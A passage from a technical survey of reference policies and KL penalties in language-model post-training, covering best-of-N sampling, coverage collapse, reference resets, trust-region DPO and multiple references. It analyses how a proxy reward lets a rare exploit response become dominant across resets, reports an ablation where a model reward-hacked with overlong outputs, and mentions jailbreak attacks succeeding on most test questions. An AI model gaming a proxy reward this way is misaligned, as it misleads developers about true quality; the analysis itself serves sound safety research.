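The first term shrinks because drawing more samples makes it more likely that one is as good as the comparator's responses. The second grows because best-of-N can make any response up to $N$ times as likely, so the mean squared error can also grow by a factor of $N$. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss grows this way in some problems.

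At the best $N$, the shortfall is roughly $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. They also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. For $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these are 0.10 and 0.03, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the worst-case ratio $C_\infty$ is as small as $C$, a well-chosen $N$ brings the shortfall close to this lower bound.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, draws from the policy

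$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the optimum under a chi-squared penalty. The algorithm estimates $\lambda$ from a batch of samples, then accepts or rejects responses with probabilities that reproduce the policy. Extra samples make the approximation more accurate without weakening the penalty, which $\beta$ sets separately.

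In the exploit example, this policy gives the exploit a probability of 0.11% at $\beta = 1$, compared with 65% under a KL penalty of the same strength. At $\beta = 0.1$, it gives the good response 99% and the exploit 1%.

The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the baseline, Phi-3-Mini, for two reward models. Best-of-N used 8,192 samples.

| Task | 1.4-billion reward model, best-of-N | Same, pessimistic | 7-billion reward model, best-of-N | Same, pessimistic |
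|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | −5.6 | −0.7 | +16.2 | +21.1 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +3.3 | +3.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The clearest difference is on GSM8K with the smaller reward model, where best-of-N made the answers worse than the baseline's. Most of the other differences are within noise. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers chose its best $\beta$ but kept $N$ fixed for best-of-N. Huang and colleagues suggest that best-of-N did well because answers in these tasks are either right or wrong, so $C$ and $C_\infty$ are equal for the ideal policy.

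### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Coverage is also central to a dispute about training with verifiable rewards. Some researchers think this training mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already give. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct.

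Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose training raises the success rate on the first prompt in the two-prompt example from 0.5 to 0.9 but lowers it on the second from 0.001 to 0.0001. Pass@1 rises from 25% to 45%, but pass@1,000 falls from 82% to 55%, and response coverage worsens from 501 to about 5,000.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

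A model given many attempts may guess the right number, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where lucky guesses are much less likely because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

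They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked only two problems. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every $k$. A weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$) did not preserve coverage. Pass@1 was similar to that of a run without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower.

#### The replies

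*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems can fall even when the model learns to solve new ones. Training only on problems with no correct answer among eight samples raised pass@256 above the base model's on both difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim by Yue and colleagues, that training never makes new problems solvable. It also suggests that much of the loss comes from continuing to train on problems the model already solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a suitable curriculum can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

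*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training helps when the base model's most common answer is correct, and does harm when the base model sometimes answers correctly but gives a particular wrong answer more often. It recommends reporting how many problems the base model solved but the trained model does not.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation. It models a policy as a mixture of strategies used across many problems, and training shifts probability toward the strategies with higher average success. If each strategy is the only one that solves some problems, every gain in pass@1 must reduce success on at least one problem.

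Suppose one strategy solves 90% of problems and another solves the remaining 10%, and the base model uses them 60% and 40% of the time. Training that moves the split to 99% and 1% raises pass@1 from 58% to 89%, but lowers pass@10 from 99.9% to 91% because the model now seldom tries the second strategy.

Liu concludes in the abstract that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", but the theorem has conditions. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can improve pass@1 without any loss. The base model is certain to overtake the trained model at large $k$ only if the hardest problems depend on strategies with below-average success. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it doesn't show whether training discovers new ones.

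*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the more sceptical view. It finds that training changed which answers a model produced, but not how the model represented arithmetic errors internally. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes an intermediate position, arguing that training mostly improves the selection of answers where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of that model's ability.

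The two sides partly disagree about what "beyond the base model" means. A language model gives every possible answer a nonzero probability. Yue and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to realistic numbers of samples. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 100,000 to one in two, the problem counts as newly solvable when $k$, the number of samples, is 256, but not when $k$ is a million. Their experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and they left open whether a model trained for longer would overtake the base model.

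### Estimating coverage

With an automatic checker, developers can sample the baseline repeatedly and count correct answers. This works for prompts on which the baseline succeeds fairly often. For the hard prompt in the two-prompt example, 100 samples would contain no correct answer 90% of the time. Leaving that prompt out would give an estimated response coverage of about 2 instead of 501. After $n$ failures in a row, developers can conclude with 95% confidence that the average number of samples needed to get a correct answer is at least about $n/3$, but they can't put an upper limit on it from those failures alone.

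These errors matter for methods that protect problems near the edge of the base model's ability. The method in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* has to identify such problems from a limited number of samples, and it doesn't protect the ones it misses.

We can't estimate how often a model solves a problem by looking up the probability it gives to one known correct solution. If the model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of two-thirds, the whole solution has a probability of about $10^{-176}$. The model might still solve the problem half the time, because a correct solution can be worded in an enormous number of other ways.

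If the comparator is an actual model, developers can estimate the coefficient by sampling from the model and averaging the probability ratios. But rare responses may account for much of the average. In this section's first example, half of the coefficient came from a response that the comparator gave 0.1% of the time. A sample of 1,000 would miss that response 37% of the time, and the estimate would then be about 1 instead of 2. The KL divergence is easier to estimate, but it gives only a lower limit on the coefficient, $e^K$, and a safety argument requires an upper limit.

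The best policy under the true reward is usually unknown, so nobody can sample from it. Developers also can't count exploits they don't know how to recognize. Even for a known kind of harmful response, finding none in 10,000 samples shows only that its rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. Training within a moderate KL budget can make responses rarer than that common.

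## References that move during training

A fixed reference policy can limit what training achieves even when the reward is correct. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a correct answer earns 1, and the penalty strength is 0.5. The KL-penalized optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the success rate stops at 6.9%. If the developers then make the trained model the new reference, which is called a reference reset, and train again with the same penalty, the optimal success rate rises to 36%. Two more rounds raise it to 80% and then 97%.

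Long training runs with verifiable rewards reach this limit. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), they stall after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL divergence comes to dominate the objective. Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL) avoids the stall by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes combining this technique with a restart of the optimizer, which keeps running averages of past gradients.

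Developers could instead keep the original reference and weaken the penalty. In the example, one round at a penalty strength of 0.125 has the same optimum as four rounds at 0.5. The argument for resets therefore depends on whether they help training reach that optimum.

### Coverage collapse

Huang and colleagues, who defined response coverage in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that training with a fixed reference can take extremely long to reach the optimum, even from a good starting model. They study REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm on which PPO and GRPO build. Their construction has one prompt and depends on how close to the maximum reward the policy has to get. For a shortfall of 0.001, it looks like this:

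| Response | Reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Nearly best | 0.997 | 1/3 |
| 1,000 worthless responses | 0 | 1/2 in total |

The starting model's response coverage is 6, so 38 samples would include the best response 99.9% of the time. REINFORCE does much worse. In this setting, each response has its own adjustable score, and a higher score makes it more likely. An update changes the score of response $y$ in proportion to

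$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. At the start, $\bar r$ is about 0.5. The nearly best response is twice as common as the best one, so its score rises about twice as fast. As it takes over, the average reward climbs towards 0.997. The best response then has an advantage of only 0.003, multiplied by a probability that is itself shrinking.

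The average reward rises throughout this phase, so a developer watching it would see steady progress and then a long plateau. Meanwhile, the probability of the best response falls from 1/6 to somewhere between 1 in 390 and 1 in 8,100. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. Their proof uses exact gradients, so unlucky sampling is not the cause. Subtracting an average reward, as GRPO does, would not help, because it leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

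#### Why the penalty acts too late

A KL penalty towards the starting model may not prevent the collapse. It discourages the policy from making the best response rare, but it has to be weak enough to allow the final improvement. To come within 0.001 of the maximum, the policy must give the best response at least twice as often as the nearly best one. The starting model gives the best response half as often as the nearly best one, so training has to raise the ratio fourfold. The optimum multiplies the ratio by $e^{0.003/\beta}$, which is at least 4 only if $\beta$ is at most about 0.0022.

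A penalty this weak hardly resists the collapse. If the best response becomes 1,000 times rarer relative to its rival, the penalty raises its effective reward relative to the rival by only $0.0022 \times \ln 1{,}000 \approx 0.015$. This correction grows only logarithmically as the response becomes rarer, and the update to the response's score shrinks in proportion to its probability, which makes recovery harder.

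Huang and colleagues prove that for a target shortfall of $\varepsilon$ and a learning rate of $a$ (at most 1/5), reaching the target and staying there takes at least

$$\frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}}{630\, a \sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

steps, whatever the penalty strength. At the largest learning rate, this is about 680 steps for a shortfall of 0.001 and 57 billion for 0.0001. For a shortfall of 0.01 it is less than one step, so the theorem rules nothing out at that accuracy. With no penalty at all, a separate bound gives about $4 \times 10^{25}$ steps for a shortfall of 0.001.

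### How resets preserve coverage

The proposed remedy, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent, combines a strong penalty with repeated resets. Starting from $\pi_0$, each stage $t$ has two steps:

1. Make the current policy $\pi_t$ the reference.
2. Train until the new policy $\pi_{t+1}$ is close to the KL-penalized optimum for that reference, which is proportional to $\pi_t(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

The strong penalty keeps each target close to the current policy, which makes the target comparatively easy to reach. If training reaches every target exactly, each stage raises the best response's probability relative to every worse response, and so improves both the average reward and the coverage of the best response.

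Real training only approximates each target, and the errors can compound. Theorem 3.1 gives a tolerance under which they do no serious damage. Write $C$ for the starting model's response coverage and $T$ for the number of stages. If every $\pi_{t+1}$ is within

$$\frac{1}{64\, C\, T^2 \log(eT)}$$

nats of its target, the final policy's average reward falls short of the maximum by at most $\beta \log(2C)/T$. On most prompts, every policy along the way also gives optimal responses at least half as often as the starting model did.

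With $\beta = 1$ and $C = 6$, reducing the shortfall to 0.01 takes 249 stages. If $C$ were 501, as in the earlier example with one easy and one hard prompt, it would take 691 stages, because the number grows only with the logarithm of $C$. The tolerance is much harder to meet. With 249 stages, each policy has to be within about 6 billionths of a nat of its target, and "most prompts" means at least 80% of them.

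#### Comparing the step counts

Huang and colleagues prove that, for a simplified version of PPO with resets and no clipping, the total number of gradient steps grows at most in proportion to $C/\varepsilon^3$, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for the scale of the problem. The table compares this guarantee with the lower bound for a fixed reference in the one-prompt construction. The last column includes only the $1/\varepsilon^3$ factor.

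| Target shortfall | Fixed reference: at least | Resets: order of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 680 steps | $10^9$ steps |
| 0.0001 | $6 \times 10^{10}$ steps | $10^{12}$ steps |
| 0.00001 | $5 \times 10^{34}$ steps | $10^{15}$ steps |

The exponential bound becomes far larger only when the required accuracy is very high. Neither column predicts how long a particular run will take.

A simulation in the paper gives a better idea of the size of the effect. It uses one prompt with 102 possible responses. The best response earns a reward of 1 and starts with a probability of 6.25%, another earns 0.8 and starts at 33%, and the rest earn nothing. With a fixed reference, the policy needed 7,364 steps to reach an average reward of 0.99. Resetting the reference every 100 steps, with a penalty about 30 times as strong, reduced this to 2,911 steps. Resetting every 10 steps reduced it to 520.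 Resets therefore made training 2.5 to 14 times as fast on a problem that the researchers designed to make the collapse visible.

#### What the theory assumes

The guarantees assume that the learner observes the reward it is supposed to maximize, so "optimal" means optimal under that reward. The full step counts also assume softmax linear policies, in which fixed features describe each response and training changes only the weights on those features. This resembles training only the last layer of a language model. The reward has to be a weighted sum of the same features. The theory treats each response as a single action and does not cover conversations or tool use.

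Within these limits, the results apply to several families of algorithms. For example, the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models were trained with a loss that has no explicit KL penalty. The loss fits $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_t)$ to each response's reward minus an average. Because $\pi_t$ is the current policy, the reference moves with every batch. Online versions of DPO can also sample from the current model, but sampling alone doesn't reset the reference, which is usually still the starting model. Huang and colleagues point out that these versions are therefore prone to the same collapse.

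In this theory, PPO's clipping stops a few responses with very large probability ratios from dominating the estimate of the objective. This differs from the benefit of resets, even though clipping already measures changes from a recent copy of the model. Whether clipping without a penalty preserves coverage is an open question.

### What resets cost when the reward is a proxy

If every stage reaches its target exactly, the stages multiply together:

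$$\pi_T(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{T r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum of a single stage with the original reference and a penalty strength of $\beta/T$. Ten stages at a penalty strength of 1 therefore end where one stage at 0.1 would. Each stage has a strong penalty, but the penalty on the total change gets weaker with every stage.

Huang and colleagues use this formula to show that resets reach the maximum reward. Their paper does not examine what the formula implies when the reward is a proxy. The table continues the earlier three-response example from the safer reference and follows the exact optimum through three stages with $\beta = 1$. The proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 10, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and −10.

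| Stage | A (ordinary) | B (good) | C (exploit) | Average true reward | KL from the last reference | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 10% | 1 in 100 million | 0.10 | – | – |
| 1 | 76.8% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 13.9% | 11.4% | 74.7% | −7.36 | 5.9 | 13.3 |
| 3 | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% | Above 99.99% | −10.0 | 0.3 | 18.4 |

The first stage makes the exploit almost 19,000 times as common, but it still looks like a success, and the exploit would appear only about twice in 10,000 samples. The reset then makes that frequency the starting point. With a fixed reference, the policy's penalty would still reflect the whole increase.

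*Scaling Up RL* gives overfitting to spurious reward signals as one reason to keep a KL penalty. Resetting the reference weakens that protection, because the penalty no longer applies to bad behavior the model learned before the reset, though it still slows further changes.

The example assumes exact optimization. In a real run, the exploit's rarity still gives some protection, because the number of samples the theory requires grows in proportion to $C$. But the number of stages depends only on the logarithm of $C$, so once training can find a rare exploit, it takes only a few more stages to make it common.

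None of this is a reason to avoid resets when the reward is accurate. In the opening example, a higher score always meant a correct answer, and repeated stages produced more correct answers. Resets are also easier to justify when developers collect new data at the same time. Huang and colleagues note that the DeepSeekMath recipe resets the reference when it retrains the reward model. If the new training data contain judgments of the current model's responses, the reward model is more likely to be accurate near the new reference.

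### How small steps add up

A smaller change at each stage doesn't remove the problem. Suppose $\beta$ is 10 in the three-response example. The exploit's probability is only 2.4% after 15 stages, but it reaches 30% after 18 and 75% after 20, the same as after two stages with $\beta = 1$. No stage moves the policy more than 0.12 nats from that stage's reference, and the 20 divergences add up to only 0.39 nats, but the final policy is 13.3 nats from the original. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so developers can't find the total drift by adding up the divergences for each stage.

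Fixed KL budgets accumulate in the same way. For an event with a probability of one in a million under the original model, the ceilings are as follows:

| Stages with 0.1 nats each | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 8.7% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 4 | 44% |
| 5 | 66% |

Each row's ceiling comes from applying the event inequality to the previous row's ceiling. A single budget of 0.5 nats, measured from the original model, would give a ceiling of only 5.1%.

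It is still possible to bound the total. If rewards span a range of $R$, one stage multiplies the probability of any response by at most $e^{R/\beta}$, so $T$ stages multiply it by at most $e^{TR/\beta}$. It follows that

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_0) \leq \frac{TR}{\beta}.$$

With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, one stage can make a response at most 2.7 times as likely. After 20 stages, the limit is 485 million times. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) contains a lemma of the same form, which limits the KL divergence from the SFT model after $t-1$ updates to $r_{\max}(t-1)/\lambda$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\lambda$ is a regularization strength. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the limit after 100 updates is 1,000 nats, which is too loose to support any conclusion about safety.

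#### Chaining guarantees about reward

Some guarantees about true reward hold up better over a series of resets than guarantees about distance. If each stage's policy is certain to do no worse than its reference, the last policy is certain to do no worse than the original. But if each stage can lose up to 0.05 units of true reward, 20 stages can lose a whole unit. Likewise, a guarantee that fails 1% of the time at each stage could fail up to 20% of the time over 20 stages.

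Each guarantee must also be valid for its own reference. The theorem on correlated proxies, for example, uses the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the reference policy. In the three-response example, that correlation is 0.99998 under the original model and 0.81 after one stage. A developer who reused the original value would be far too confident about the second stage. Remeasuring the correlation might not help, because 1,000 samples from the new reference would miss the exploit 83% of the time.

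### Moving the reference in DPO

DPO has a reference policy too, and Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update it during training. They call the resulting methods trust-region methods and test two kinds of update. A hard update copies the current model into the reference every $\tau$ steps. A soft update mixes the weights of the two models after every step:

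$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow m\,\theta + (1-m)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

The researchers were motivated by how DPO's loss changes during training. DPO gives each pair of responses a weight that shrinks as the model separates the preferred response from the rejected one more than the reference does. The weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.047 when this separation, multiplied by $\beta$, reaches 3. The loss surface also becomes flatter, which the researchers suggest makes it hard to reverse a bad trend, such as probability shifting to responses outside the dataset. A hard update resets the separation to zero and the weight to 0.5.

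In a toy problem, plain DPO moved probability to sequences outside the preference data, while both kinds of update reduced the probability of those sequences. The table gives win rates, as judged by GPT-4, on two chat benchmarks for 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models with $m = 0.8$ and $\tau = 32$.

| Starting model and benchmark | DPO | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-adjusted) | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
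| Base, Arena-Hard | 15.9% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-adjusted) | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Instruct, Arena-Hard | 32.6% | 34.7% | 32.4% |

The gains are large for the model that started from Llama's pretrained base version and small for the one that started from Meta's chat model. The DPO figures come from an earlier paper with the same setup, so differences between the training runs could account for part of the gap.

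Performance depends heavily on how often the reference is updated. On a dialogue dataset, a 2.8-billion-parameter model with hard updates every 512 steps beat plain DPO in 41.8% of comparisons and lost 34.2%. With updates every 64 steps, it won only 29.6% and lost 51.0%. The Llama models did best with updates every 32 steps but became unstable when the interval was shorter than 16. One pass over their data takes about 480 steps, so the best setting updated the reference about 15 times. The best interval for dialogue allowed only two updates.

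Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted quality against the KL divergence from the SFT model. GPT-4 scored answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. At small divergences, DPO and the trust-region versions scored about the same. At larger ones, DPO's scores fell earlier, while the trust-region versions reached a higher peak. This is good evidence that quality depends on the path a model takes during training, not just on its distance from the SFT model. It doesn't show that distance is harmless, because a sample of 150 answers could easily miss rare failures.

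### Keeping a tie to the original model

ProRL's resets and hard updates both remove any direct tie to the original model. Soft updates weaken that tie gradually, but it can still fade quickly. With $m = 0.6$, the original model's share of the reference weights is only 0.01% after ten steps, and the reference is essentially a slightly older copy of the current model.

Other methods average weights to retain some of the original model. WARP (Ramé et al., 2024) uses a slowly moving average of the policy's weights as the reference. At the end of each round, it merges several separately trained policies, then moves the merged weights partway back towards the model that began the round. Elastic Reset (Noukhovitch et al., 2023) resets the policy instead of the reference. It periodically replaces the policy with a moving average of its own weights, then restarts that average from the original model,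 so the original weights keep re-entering the average even without a KL penalty.

#### Penalizing distance from both models

A more direct approach is to penalize distance from the original and current models together. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, use the penalty

$$\beta\,\Big(\alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + (1-\alpha)\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)\Big),$$

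where $\alpha$ sets the original model's share. They prove that this has the same effect as a single penalty towards a mixed reference, proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$. If the original gives a response a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the current model gives it 1%, an equal mixture gives it about 1 in 1,000 before rescaling.

The formula also shows how strong the tie is in the long run. If every update is exact, the policy after $t$ updates is proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{s_t r}$, where

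$$s_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,s_t + \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

Without a tie ($\alpha = 0$), $s_t$ grows forever, but with one it levels off at $1/(\alpha\beta)$, so the policy approaches the optimum for the original reference with a penalty strength of $\alpha\beta$. This limits the drift, but the policy can still drift far. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the exploit still reaches 75% with a share of $\alpha = 0.5$. He and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$ in their ablations, which gives an equivalent penalty strength of only 0.005.

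Their algorithm, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), samples responses from the current model and then trains on them as in supervised fine-tuning, with a weight for each response:

$$\left(\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{\alpha} e^{A(y)/\beta}$$

Here $A(y)$ is the response's reward relative to the other samples for the same prompt, after normalization. The left-hand factor reduces the weight of responses that have become more common than they were in the original model. If a response is 1,000 times as common and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the factor is about 0.5. The code caps the total weight, so the updates only approximate the exact formula.

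He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model using rewards from a larger Qwen model. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred each trained model's responses to the original's.

| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 78.8% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% | 92.4% |

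DAR's advantage is largest on summaries and almost disappears on harmlessness. In a separate test with a learned reward model, its length-adjusted win rate against the original model was 54.2%, compared with 52.3% for the best rival. DAR also changes the training algorithm, so these results don't isolate the effect of the mixed reference. In a closer comparison, adding the two-part penalty to PPO raised its helpfulness win rate over the original model from 80.9% to 88.4%, and adding clipping as well raised it to 90.4%.

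### Evidence on reward hacking and safety

The clearest sign of trouble comes from an experiment in the same paper, in which He and colleagues varied $\alpha$ while holding $\beta$ at 0.05. As $\alpha$ decreased, measured performance improved and the responses became longer. At $\alpha = 0$, where only the penalty towards the current model remained, the model showed reward hacking. Its responses were unnecessarily long, and 8% of them never produced the marker that ends a response. We would expect this from the formula for repeated stages when the tie to the original disappears. However, this is one ablation on one task, and the failure was easy to see.

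The safety results for trust-region DPO are less informative. The updated versions scored higher than plain DPO for harmlessness at the best settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues also attacked the Llama models with two automated methods for getting a model to break its rules. One succeeded 100% of the time against every model. The other's best single template worked on between 94% and 99% of the test questions, whether or not training had updated the reference. The attacks already succeeded so often against plain DPO that the test could hardly detect any further loss of safety.

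These experiments compare finished models, so they can't show whether harm builds up from one reset to the next. A direct test would use the same proxy reward throughout, reset the reference several times, and measure the true reward and the rate of unsafe responses after each reset. It would also need a comparison run that kept the reference fixed and reached the same proxy reward score. Otherwise, the extra training could explain any harm.

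## Choosing a baseline in practice

Most developers use the SFT model as the reference because they already have it. Several studies have tried other choices and measured what changed, though not all of them held everything else fixed.

### Changing the reference in DPO

Liu, Liu and Cohan ran the most direct test in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They used DPO to train two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, one from the Mistral family and one called Tulu 2, on about 64,000 pairs of responses that GPT-4 had scored. They measured each model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0. Their first experiment used the SFT model as the reference and varied only the penalty strength. The last column shows how often the Mistral model assigned the higher probability to the better response in a pair.

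| Penalty strength | Mistral, win rate | Tulu 2, win rate | Mistral, pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | 8.5% | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 9.4% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 10.0% | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 10.5% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | Output broke down | 70.4% |

Earlier recipes for both models had used 0.1, so a penalty five to ten times weaker worked better. But halving Tulu 2's best value left the model slightly below its score before DPO. With a weak penalty, a few tokens changed in probability far more than the rest. The probability of the end-of-response marker fell the most, so the outputs became longer.

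The researchers then kept the same starting models but used stronger models as the reference. The table gives the best win rate across several penalty strengths.

| Reference | Reference's own win rate | Mistral after DPO | Tulu 2 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own SFT model | 7.6% or 8.5% | 16.3% | 10.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.6% | 20.3% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 15.4% | 11.2% |

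Liu, Liu and Cohan conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the model in training, perhaps because the two share an architecture or pretraining data. Their four combinations are weak evidence for that rule. With about 800 test prompts, the standard error is around one percentage point, so Tulu 2's gain from the Llama reference could be noise. The Mistral model's four-point gain is more convincing, as is the damage the Mistral reference did to Tulu 2, whose output broke down at every penalty strength of 0.1 or less.

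The Mistral gain may have little to do with the preference data. It was almost as large (a win rate of 18.7%) at a penalty strength of 10, where DPO's loss is close to zero once the model separates each pair slightly more than the reference does. Training at that strength mostly teaches the model to rank responses as the stronger reference model does. The trained model also scored just below its reference, which was the same size, so a developer who could deploy the reference would have gained nothing from the training.

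### What a distilled reference leaves out

Developers often produce a small model by distillation, which means training it to imitate a large model's outputs, and then align it. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue for aligning the large model before distilling it. Distillation keeps common behaviour but tends to lose rare behaviour. If good behaviour is rare in the large model, the distilled reference may therefore give it almost no probability. Alignment training then seldom samples that behaviour, and the penalty for departing from the reference limits how common it can become.

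The formula for the KL-penalized optimum shows how strong this resistance is. To reach a probability of 50%, a one-in-a-million response needs a reward lead of $\beta \ln 10^6$ over the alternatives. At the penalty strength of 0.7 that Cha and Cho used for language models, the required lead is 9.7, but their reward could not exceed about 8.5.

They also argue that DPO's gradient vanishes on pairs whose preferred response is very rare under the reference, but their derivation assumes that the model already finds the two responses about equally likely. The model usually equals the reference at the start of training, so such a pair starts with its full gradient weight of 0.5. The danger is that the weight falls before the model ranks the preferred response higher. Suppose the reference gives the preferred response a probability of one in a million and the rejected one 10%. At $\beta = 0.7$,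 the weight has dropped to 0.047 by the time the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's has grown 73-fold, when the preferred response is still about 1,400 times less likely. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ranking would reverse long before the weight fell that far.

Cha and Cho first tested the order of alignment and distillation on points in a plane. The true distribution had eight clusters, the larger model had six, and the distilled model had three or four. The reward was highest near one chosen cluster. They ran PPO, GRPO and DPO 20 times per setting. Aligning the larger model before distilling it gave higher reward in nearly every setting, and more training did not make up the difference when distillation came first. Aligning first also made the results vary less between runs, except when DPO used a fixed dataset.

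They then compared the two orders on SmolLM2 language models, with three runs each. In one order, they aligned a model with 360 million parameters and then distilled it to 135 million. In the other, they aligned the 135-million-parameter model directly. Aligning first again gave higher reward with both PPO and DPO. But the two reference models differed in size as well as in what they covered. The reward also favoured text to which a low-temperature copy of the larger model assigned high probability, so the target was common text instead of rare text. The experiment supports aligning before distilling, at least for very small models and a single prompt (the word "The"), but it does not establish that the loss of rare behaviour caused the difference.

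Losing rare behaviour can also help. In the three-response example, the reference that made the exploit rarer was the safer of the two. A reference with broad coverage is therefore better when the reward is reliable on rare responses and riskier when it isn't.

### Several references at once

A developer who trusts no single model might penalize distance from several. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution. A weighted average of KL penalties has the same optimum as one penalty towards a combined reference, the normalized geometric mean

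$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = \frac{1}{F} \prod_i \pi_i(y)^{\alpha_i},$$

where $\pi_i$ are the separate references, the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, and $F$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The penalty towards both the original and the current model is a special case. Earlier work had used an approximation based on the harmonic mean. If the penalty uses KL in the opposite order, the combined reference is the ordinary average.

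If any one reference gives a response zero probability, the geometric mean does too, whereas the ordinary average does so only if every reference does. Language models seldom give a response exactly zero probability, so in practice one reference can make a response less likely under the geometric mean but seldom rules it out.

Combining references can give strange results when they disagree. Suppose one model nearly always gives response A, another nearly always gives B, and both give a faulty response, C, 1% of the time. The table shows the combined reference with equal weights.

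| Response | First model | Second model | Geometric mean (exact) | Harmonic mean (approximation) | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.9% | 0.1% | 43.1% | 14.3% | 49.5% |
| B | 0.1% | 98.9% | 43.1% | 14.3% | 49.5% |
| C (shared fault) | 1% | 1% | 13.7% | 71.4% | 1% |

The shared fault becomes 14 times as likely before the reward has any effect, because C is the only response to which neither model assigns a very low probability. Using several references therefore suppresses faults that only one of them has but can amplify those they share, and models trained on similar data probably share many.

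The reported KL divergence can mislead here too. Any policy's average KL divergence from the separate references equals its divergence from the combined reference plus $-\log F$, which is 2.6 nats in this example. A policy could therefore have a logged divergence of zero from the combined reference and still be, on average, 2.6 nats from the two real models.

The paper is theoretical, and its guarantees assume that the compared responses came from the combined reference. A developer with an existing dataset would need to collect new comparisons or accept that the data doesn't match this assumption.

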